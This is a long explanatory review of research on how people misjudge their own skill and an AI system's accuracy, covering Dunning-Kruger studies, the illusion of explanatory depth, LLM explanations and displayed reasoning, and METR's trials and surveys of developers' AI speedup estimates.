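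The improvement in fit was also slight. The squared error of the predictions fell by 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, though much of that error is variation between individuals, which neither model is meant to explain. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that the two models' predictions differ only at extreme scores. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarter, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two models were practically indistinguishable. Jansen and colleagues also did not observe ε directly, but inferred it from people's guesses about their total scores, without asking which answers they thought were right.

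Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, ran the same kind of analysis as Gignac and Zajenkowski on nationally representative data from a British birth cohort, and did find the effect. They measured ability with 18 tests that the children had taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which leaves much less room for luck than a single test. For self-assessment, they used how clever the children thought they were, and how well they thought they did at school, at 10 and 16. Boys tended to overrate themselves and girls to underrate themselves, but the effect was not specific to either sex. Hiller's worry applies here too, since nobody knows how many points of ability correspond to feeling clever. The children also had years of marks and teachers' comments to go on, which may partly explain why this result differs from Gignac and Zajenkowski's.

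The pattern of overestimation therefore remains, and researchers on both sides of the dispute accept it. Most of it probably arises because people at every level of skill judge their own ability poorly and people generally tend to rate themselves above average. Poor performers may well have even less insight into their ability, but this additional effect is small where researchers have found it, and they do not always find it. Low skill alone is a poor reason to assume that somebody is deluded about their ability. A candidate's opinion of their own ability, whether they are good or bad, is weak evidence for anyone choosing people to supervise a machine.

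The marking exercise is the part of the 1999 paper most relevant to supervision, and it does not depend on self-ratings. Students who were bad at grammar were also bad at marking it. The groups had only 17 and 19 students, and the result is close to a tautology, because somebody who believes a wrong answer is right will mark it right. But an organisation faces the same difficulty when it asks a novice to check an AI system's work.

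### The logic test with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States Jansen and colleagues' 20 logic problems, with ChatGPT beside the problems on the screen. ChatGPT ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants had to send it at least one message about each problem before answering, and they could use a button to copy the problem for pasting into the chat.

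Participants who used ChatGPT scored 12.98 on average but guessed that they had scored 16.50, an overestimate of 3.5 points. Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no help, scored 9.45 on average and guessed 10.86, an overestimate of 1.4 points. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so the participants who used it did slightly worse than if they had just submitted its answers.

Their confidence in individual answers would also have been a poor guide to which ones to check. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

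Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. The averages at each score do not obviously support this:

| Score | People | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower | 110 | 10.82 | 15.34 | 4.52 |
| 14 | 59 | 14 | 17.39 | 3.39 |
| 15 | 55 | 15 | 17.40 | 2.40 |
| 16 | 22 | 16 | 17.68 | 1.68 |

The lowest scorers overestimated by nearly three points more than the highest, and the difference was statistically significant. Fernandes and colleagues base their conclusion on a statistical model instead. It describes how likely a person is to believe that they got a problem right:

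probability = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill at the task, b is a bias shared by the whole group, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. σ sets how strongly beliefs respond to skill, though Fernandes and colleagues call it noise. When σ is 1, beliefs rise in step with skill. When it is larger, they rise more slowly, so low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. Jansen and colleagues' participants had a b of 0.23 and a σ of 1.78. The ChatGPT users' bias was about twice as large, at 0.45, but their σ was 1.01, so their beliefs rose almost in step with skill.

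Even with σ at 1, overestimates shrink towards the top of the scale, because nobody can guess more than 20. A rough calculation with the fitted values gives an overestimate of 3.4 points for somebody who scored 10.8 and 2.0 points for somebody who scored 16. So the scale's upper limit may account for much of the slope in the table, although that slope is steeper than the calculated one.

A positive b is a general upward bias, and a σ above 1 means that guesses respond weakly to skill. The percentile calculation had the same two ingredients. Their presence in people who worked alone and their disappearance with ChatGPT do not show that the unskilled have worse insight or that AI improved anyone's insight.

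The bunched scores are a bigger problem. More than half the participants scored exactly 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher, probably because most people submitted ChatGPT's answers, including the same few mistakes. When describing how they had worked, 59% reported relying on it heavily. The scores vary so little that it is hard to tell how guesses change with skill. It is also unclear whether they measure the participants' skill or ChatGPT's. Someone who scored 16 may be no better at logic than someone who scored 13, and may just have been luckier with ChatGPT's replies. Kruger and Dunning's claim was about people who lack a skill, but Fernandes and colleagues never tested their participants' logic without ChatGPT. They acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware, without removing the underlying effect.

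Study 1 had no control group of its own. Jansen and colleagues had recruited their participants several years earlier from a different website, so the two samples may differ in more than access to ChatGPT. To address this, the researchers divided 452 people in Study 2 into a group with ChatGPT and a group without, and promised a bonus to anyone whose guess matched their score, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. The group with ChatGPT scored higher but overestimated their scores despite the bonus. The least skilled overestimated the most in the group without ChatGPT, while overestimation was uniform across skill levels in the group with it.

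Study 2 makes it much more likely that working with ChatGPT inflates people's guesses about how well they did on these problems, and that a lack of effort is not the reason. It is weaker evidence for the claim about the Dunning-Kruger effect, because if most people in the ChatGPT group again pasted in the problems and accepted the replies, their scores would bunch together again, whatever the other group did.

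Participants also had to use ChatGPT on every problem. People who can choose might ask for help only when they are stuck, and having to choose might make them think about how sure they are. Aalto University, the lead researchers' institution, reports in its announcement *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and treats this as blind trust. The set-up may partly explain this, since it required one prompt and made it easy to paste. In Study 1, participants sent 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per problem, so at least some of them asked again.

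### What the ChatGPT users misjudged

Dolan reports one suggested explanation, that fluent answers make people feel they have understood a problem. Other answers from the same participants suggest a simpler one, that they expected to do well from the start. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants, before they had seen any problems, how many they would solve with ChatGPT, and they said 15.96 on average. Afterwards they said 16.50. Almost all of the overestimate was therefore there before ChatGPT had produced any answers.

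Participants also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. After the test, their average guess was 17.74 out of 20, about four points too high. The guesses vary so widely that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but the averages were 17.7 and 18.0 in the two score groups without this problem. Somebody who believes ChatGPT gets nearly 18 and mostly submits its answers will naturally expect a score of 16 or 17.

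Their average estimate of how many problems they could solve without AI hardly changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 after it, so 20 problems with ChatGPT had not made them think they were better at logic themselves. Both estimates were probably too high, since Jansen and colleagues' participants averaged 9.45. They also overestimated their performance on the test, and the main cause seems to have been that they thought too highly of ChatGPT.

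This difference matters for oversight because people who overrate themselves may refuse good advice, as He and colleagues' logic experiment suggested, while people who overrate the machine accept bad advice. Lowering people's opinion of their own reasoning would do little for the ChatGPT users, who needed to know that the AI got about a third of these problems wrong. The result also depends on how well GPT-4o did. If it had solved 18 of the 20 problems, the same guesses would have been roughly right or a little low. Software developers have similarly overestimated how much AI speeds up their work.

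### AI literacy

The finding about AI literacy attracted the most attention. Participants filled in a 31-item questionnaire on how well they understood AI technically, could appraise it critically and could use it in practice. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their test scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21. Aalto University calls this a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect and quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

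That is too strong, because a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimates. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical use were 0.10 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small. The questionnaire also relies on people's ratings of their own literacy. Someone who rates their technical knowledge generously is likely to guess a high test score too, and that alone could produce the correlation. Reported technical understanding had no detectable relation to actual scores.

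The data give a reason to doubt that people who know about AI are automatically better at judging their work with it. Fernandes and colleagues see this as a challenge to policies that rely on AI literacy, including the EU's AI Act. But nobody in the study received training, so it cannot show whether teaching people about AI would make them more or less overconfident. Training that showed participants how often ChatGPT fails on LSAT problems might have corrected their overconfidence.

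### Whether the Dunning-Kruger label fits AI users

In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, everyone overestimated their performance, and the link between low skill and overestimation appeared to weaken. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, therefore argues that commentators' common metaphor of AI as an amplifier of the Dunning-Kruger effect is wrong. The metaphor assumes that AI strengthens the link by letting people produce polished work, which makes the least competent even more sure of themselves.

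Koch proposes the term "metacognitive decoupling" instead. The quality of people's output is a reasonable sign of what they understand when they work without AI, but AI can improve the output a great deal while barely changing their understanding. Koch argues that people judge themselves by the output, so their self-assessments rise with it and their calibration stagnates or gets worse. His best example of output improving without understanding is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Those who practised mathematics with a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than a control group when they later worked without it. A version of the tutor designed to protect learning raised practice performance by 127% and avoided much of the later loss.

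Koch is right that a "low performer" on a test taken with ChatGPT may be someone who received worse answers, rather than someone who could not do the task, as the term used to mean. However, his paper is a synthesis with no new data, and its account of self-assessment does not fit its central study very well. If people judged themselves by their output, the ChatGPT users' guesses should have risen about as much as their scores. The guesses rose considerably more, and they were high before there was any output to judge. The flattened link between skill and overestimation also comes from the experiment with the bunched scores.

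People with AI help don't always overestimate their performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, compared several ways of working with an LLM assistant with working without AI. Participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, those with an ordinary assistant guessed 0.53 points too low and those without AI guessed 0.93 points too low, but the differences across the groups were within chance. Participants' confidence was also a better guide to their errors than in Fernandes and colleagues' first study. When a right and a wrong answer by the same person were compared, the person had been more confident in the right one about 70% of the time with the assistant and 75% without AI. The figure for a typical participant in Fernandes and colleagues' study was around 60%.

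## The illusion of understanding, from household devices to search engines and chatbots

Koch argues that AI can improve people's work while barely changing what they understand. People may not notice, because they judge their own understanding poorly even without a machine's help. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday devices in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They found that people believe they can explain how something works until they have to, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

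### Zips, locks and helicopters

*Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describe the procedure, which later researchers have mostly copied:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
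3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, in which each step causes the next, and rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a question that takes real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and rate themselves a third time.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rate, in the light of it, how much they knew at the start.

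Ratings fell by roughly one point between the first rating and the one after the test question. Ylikoski reports that many participants were shocked at how little they knew. After participants read the expert's text, Rozenblit and Keil also asked how well they now understood the device, and ratings went back up.

The fall was much smaller for facts, such as capital cities, and for film plots, and there was none for procedures, such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would have shown up in all of these, so something about explanations must make them harder to judge.

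Keil's suggestions, which Ylikoski sets out, explain much of the difference. Someone unsure whether they know the capital of Hungary can find out at once by trying to name it. An explanation of how a lock works has no obvious end point, so it is hard to tell in advance whether one could finish it. People also explain locks far less often than they cook pasta, so they have few past failures to judge by. Two other causes apply mainly to things with working parts. Knowing that the brakes stop the car can feel like knowing how they do it. People can also see many of an object's parts when it is in front of them, and they mistake this for remembering how it works. Lawson found that most people, including many expert cyclists, could not correctly draw or pick out the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

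### What the fall in ratings measures

The question "How well do you understand a zip?" is ambiguous. A person might give themselves a 6 because they can use one, then drop to a 4 on learning that the researcher meant how the hooks and slider work. The drop would then reflect a new reading of the question as much as a lower opinion of themselves.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this objection on 83 undergraduates, using a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Half of the students received the original wording, while the other half rated how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The clearer wording reduced the fall by 0.6 standard deviations, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that it removed the fall entirely for the air pump. (Their combined analysis seems to count each student twice, once per device,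 but the reduction also holds for each device separately.)

Pictures of a device's insides have a similar effect. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024), 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw each device whole gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, and those who saw it taken apart or opened up gave 4.22. Without having to explain anything, seeing the parts was enough to make students realize they had been thinking about how to use the device, not how it works.

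This confusion between using a thing and knowing how it works cannot fully explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates, though ratings fell perhaps a little less than for devices. And their participants had seen a detailed example of a mechanical explanation before giving any ratings. But a supervisor can still confuse the two with AI. Someone who uses a system every day knows well what it is for and how to get results from it, and may mistake this for knowing why it produces them.

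Another doubt is whether explaining something only exposes gaps in one's knowledge of that thing, as the usual account holds, or lowers confidence more broadly. In three preregistered experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people who had tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Ratings often fall the second time people give them, whatever happens in between, so the second and third experiments included a group that explained nothing. More people seem to have dropped out of one group than the other, which could have biased the comparison, although Meyers and colleagues point out that the effect was smaller in the experiment with more selective dropout.

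The illusion is real despite these objections, but it is probably smaller than the original experiments suggest. Some of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding comes from the wording, and some from a general loss of confidence that has little to do with the thing they explained.

### Searching the internet

In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people mistook what they could see in an object for what they knew. *Searching for Explanations* (Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil, 2015) tested whether people make the same mistake with the internet. One group looked up the answers to a few questions, such as how a zip works, and another considered the same questions without going online. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, such as the weather or American history, without outside help. The group that had searched rated itself about half a point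 higher on a 1-to-7 scale.

Participants were randomly assigned to search or not, and reading about zips does not teach people about the weather. The two groups should therefore have known equally much about the weather, and at least one of them must have misjudged its own knowledge. It may have been the group that did not search. The results of Meyers and colleagues suggest that having to answer the zip question without searching might have lowered that group's confidence on other topics.

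Fisher and colleagues' controls make that unlikely. In one experiment, both groups spent the same time on the same text, and the only difference was whether they had found it through a search. The searchers still rated themselves higher. They might have been counting the internet as part of their abilities, so the researchers also asked people how active their brains would be while they answered, and the searchers expected more activity. Searching did not raise people's confidence about questions that the internet could not answer, which rules out a general boost in confidence. But it raised their ratings even when the search turned up nothing useful, so the act of searching seems to matter more than anything people learn from it.

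*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. Participants rated their ability to explain things higher after searching for explanations than after merely reading the same ones. Adrian Ward's *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021) reports a similar effect for general-knowledge questions, in eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who had used Google predicted that they would know more on a later test without it.

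Access to the internet can also make people more cautious. In *Answers at Your Fingertips* (2015), Ferguson, McLean and Risko let some participants look up any answer they said they did not know. These participants volunteered fewer answers, but the answers they gave were more often right. This is compatible with findings that searching the internet makes people overconfident, because being able to look something up gives people a reason to admit ignorance, which they no longer have once they have looked it up. But the study is evidence against the simple claim that the internet makes people think they know everything.

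All of this concerns people's opinion of themselves. People can also overestimate the AI they work with, as the logic test with ChatGPT showed, and explanations encourage them to do so.

### Longer explanations and the reader's confidence

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Users do not normally see these probabilities, but the probability of the option the model picks can serve as a measure of its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared this confidence in GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with how often each model was right and how likely readers thought it was to be right. Readers saw each question with the model's answer and explanation. Many questions came from academic exams, so readers often had little else by which to judge the answer.

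Readers thought the models were more accurate than they were, and the models' internal confidence was closer to the truth. Readers were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two faults are different, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Model's internal confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 80% |
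| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 80% |

The model gets 70 answers right and the reader expects 80, a modest overestimate. The larger problem is that all 100 explanations sound equally good, so a reader with time to check 50 answers can only pick them at random and will find about 15 of the 30 errors. A reader who could see the model's internal confidence would check the answers in the second row and find 25.

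Researchers measure this ability by how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The reader in the example scores 50%, the same as guessing, and the model's internal confidence scores 74%. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored roughly 60%, against roughly 75% for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it never reached the readers.

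Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, though these answers were no more accurate and the extra length did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. People can also become more confident after learning very little. In an experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane, which a professional pilot called "100% useless", and became more confident that they could land one safely themselves.

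The models tested are now old, and readers' high opinion of a model's accuracy would be closer to the truth if the model were better. But a better model would not obviously help readers find the errors that remain. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, readers overestimated its accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the main problem was the models' default wording, rather than an inability of readers to use cues about uncertainty.

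The experiment measured what people believed about answers they could not check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments that measured what people do. In one of them, by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to rely on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and people asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas a list of sources at least makes the answer easier to check.

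### Displayed reasoning

Reasoning models produce a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many products show users this text or a summary of it. Both look like explanations of how the model reached its answer, but they may leave out what determined it, and a different, smaller model may have written the summary.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display invites people to defer. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to think, and so seem like something that could make a judgement for the user. They add that this alone does not produce deference, since most people would not let a random stranger calculate a drug dose, even though strangers can think. Users must also believe that the system is more competent than they are, a belief the researchers trace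 to decades of marketing and to weak studies that compared AI with doctors. They conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites is suggestive, such as a finding that people may trust an output more when it comes with an explanation, even one whose content is random. It also cites the weaker evidence that fewer than 1% of people click through from Google's AI summaries to check the source. Many of the rest probably wanted a quick answer to something unimportant, and not clicking is a poor measure of whether they believed the summary.

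Seeing inside a device does not always make people more confident that they understand it. Zemla and Corral found that people rated their understanding lower when they saw dismantled staplers. This is probably because viewers had to work out how the parts connect, whereas a chain of thought supplies the connections in fluent prose. If so, a more polished chain of thought should inflate confidence more, and a tidy summary may be worse than the messy original. Nobody seems to have tested this. Withholding the chain of thought would also have drawbacks, because it sometimes contains a visible mistake, and Lack and colleagues themselves accept that it makes outputs easier to evaluate and moderate.

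### Illusions of understanding in science

Well before LLMs, Ylikoski doubted that scientists are safer from this illusion than students asked to explain a zip. He argued that scientists use the same minds as everyone else, and that their training and journals focus far more on data and methods than on what makes an explanation good. Scientists also lack the expert's text that participants read in step five, because nobody has the right answer yet. And they depend on colleagues in other fields whose work they are not competent to judge.

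Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) extended the worry to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*. They reviewed scientists' hopes that AI will digest the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse datasets too large for people to handle, and judge papers and grant proposals. They argue that AI is easy to trust too much in each of these roles because it seems to overcome human limits. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because an AI model predicts it, which is the illusion of explanatory depth again. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that AI tools can test. And they may think the tools have no point of view, when the tools reflect the views in their training data and those of their makers.

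The last two illusions are about whole fields. If one kind of tool becomes cheap and productive, scientists will drift towards the questions it suits, and fewer people in a field that has lost its other methods will be able to notice what it is missing. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more but understand less. They infer this from research on lay people and from the history of science, and did not measure any scientist's understanding before and after using AI. The first step of the inference is fairly secure, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* likewise suggests that people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. The prediction about whole fields is much more speculative.

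Keil himself replies, in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), that nobody has ever understood very much alone. He argues that lay people's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists' may not be so different, but science works because scientists have learned to use what other people understand. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that every scientific explanation is incomplete. He argues that scientists can accept this without being under an illusion if they treat their explanations as provisional, and that habits such as registering predictions in advance help expose the gaps.

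The reply is right that relying on others is normal, and a patient who takes a doctor's word is usually being sensible. Messeri and Crockett can accept this, because they object to people relying on a source while believing that they understand the subject, or relying on it without good grounds. The grounds for relying on a colleague include their reputation, the chance to question them, and the likelihood that somebody will eventually expose their mistakes. Some of these also apply to AI. Lack and colleagues accept that a researcher can reasonably have a chatbot summarise articles she has chosen herself, provided she compares the summary with the originals and knows that the chatbot does not check whether the articles are true or whether she has missed any relevant ones. She needs to understand what the tool can and cannot do, which takes far less knowledge than understanding how it works.

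### The supervisor who feels they understand

Ylikoski describes the sense of understanding as a signal that people know enough and can stop looking. The signal is useful because nobody has time to understand everything fully, but anything that produces the feeling also ends the search. A supervisor who reads a clear, detailed justification for an AI's recommendation may stop there when they should start checking it, and the experiments give no reason to think the feeling is much weaker when the recommendation is wrong.

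Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that others can test by asking what would happen if things were different. Suppose a system recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's short employment history. A supervisor who understands the system should be able to write down what it would recommend if the applicant had worked for ten years. The supervisor can then change the entry and check the prediction. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was not the deciding one, or not the only one. If it changes as predicted, the supervisor has learned something about how the system works, but not whether refusing the loan was right. Judging that requires evidence from outside the system, such as how similar applicants have repaid.

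Having supervisors explain each output in their own words takes less work, and it would probably make them less sure of themselves. But Meyers and colleagues found that a failed explanation also lowers people's confidence in things they did not try to explain. A supervisor who doubts everything a little more will catch some extra errors but also reject some extra right answers. In the 100 cases, making twice as many overrides of the same quality lowered the score.

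A supervisor can still reasonably accept outputs they do not understand if the system has a good record on similar cases. Their approval then rests on that record, so an organisation should not count it as an independent check.

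## Software developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Most people who use an AI system rely on their impression of how much it has helped them, because they have no measured record of its performance. Software developers should form more accurate impressions than most people, since many use AI every day and can see how long their work takes. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, compared experienced developers' impressions with measurements of how long their work took. The developers believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, but their work had taken about a fifth longer with AI than without it.

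### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
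3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them, but could ignore it if they thought it wouldn't help. They chose their own tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues separately asked experts to predict the result.

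| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed 48 minutes, but the measured time was 71.

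A simple comparison of average times would have given an increase of 34%. By chance, though, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not influence the forecasts. β therefore measures how much AI changed the time for tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is a ratio of times, and a β of 0.174 means tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI.

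The evidence for the slowdown itself is fairly weak because the study had only 16 developers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, which only just excludes zero and widens somewhat under a method that allows for differences between developers. Misreported times don't seem to explain the slowdown. On tasks with screen recordings, it was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' reports.

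The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. If AI had made no difference, their estimate would still have been wrong by 20 percentage points, and a true saving of 20% lies far outside the confidence interval. But this evidence comes from only 16 people looking back on one study, and METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

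### Why the developers did not notice

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. They misjudged only the difference AI made, which nobody could observe directly because each developer did each task once. Each developer did about 15 tasks on average, ranging from minutes to hours. METR needed all 246 tasks to detect a difference, so no single developer could have detected it from their own experience.

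That explains why they missed a slowdown, but not why they thought AI had saved them time. They probably kept their initial belief, since their estimate moved only from 24% to 20%. The people who took a logic test with ChatGPT had likewise expected high scores before they began. Or the developers may have confused effort with time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also spent somewhat more of it doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting may not feel like work. Becker and colleagues tested neither explanation.

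Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, which would be about 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks the developers already knew well, though the researchers warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. Developers complained that the AI did not know their projects' unwritten rules. This is plausible for old projects averaging over a million lines of code, but harder to measure.

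One of the five is the developers' misjudgement. They were free to stop using AI, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have done so. Some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, but developers who knew they were working more slowly would not have reported a 20% time saving.

A common objection is that the developers were inexperienced with Cursor, which only 44% of them had used before. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero.

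### The repeat, and why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they do not trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%), and 4% less among the 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

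The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

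If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the measured saving falls to about 8%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave reason to doubt their judgement about AI. However, people can overrate AI's average benefit and still know roughly where it helps most, and they are unlikely to be wrong about a difference as large as that between two hours and 20.

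The tools have also improved. Developers did most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. After talking to participants in the repeat, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models have kept improving rapidly since then. The 19% slowdown is therefore very weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now.

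However, developers still lack a good comparison for judging AI's effect. They do each task only once, either with AI or without it, and those who now always use AI have to rely on increasingly old memories of working without it. Some also run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait, which makes it hard to tell even how long a task took. Large gains should be easier to notice than small ones, but judging whether AI makes work two or four times faster is much harder than noticing that it helps.

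### Speed and value in the 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gains in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times across three questions.

Estimates of how much AI increases speed and how much it increases value can differ without either being wrong. For example, a researcher used to spend a four-hour afternoon on one analysis. With AI, the analysis takes two hours, and she spends the other two building an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken ten hours by hand, but it is worth only as much to her project as one hour of analysis without AI. Her afternoon's output would have taken 14 hours without AI, so she is working 3.5 times as fast. That output is worth five hours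 of analysis without AI instead of four, or 1.25 times as much as before.

Some respondents also seem to have exaggerated. METR examined seven who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and concluded that the two whose public work it could see had overstated the gain. Looking back a year later, respondents put their gain in value in March 2025 at about 1.3 times. Around that time, the developers in the first trial wrongly believed they were saving 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The questions and the people differ, but hindsight does not seem to have made people more modest about the early tools.

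METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their answers. They may equally have overcorrected, or do work that suits AI less. Subtracting the error found in 2025 from a 2026 estimate would not reliably correct it. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

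### Staff estimates as evidence that AI is accelerating AI research

METR studies developers partly because AI companies employ so many of them. If AI helps a company build better models faster, and those models help even more, capabilities could improve too quickly for safety research and regulation to keep up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause of the speedup.

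In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

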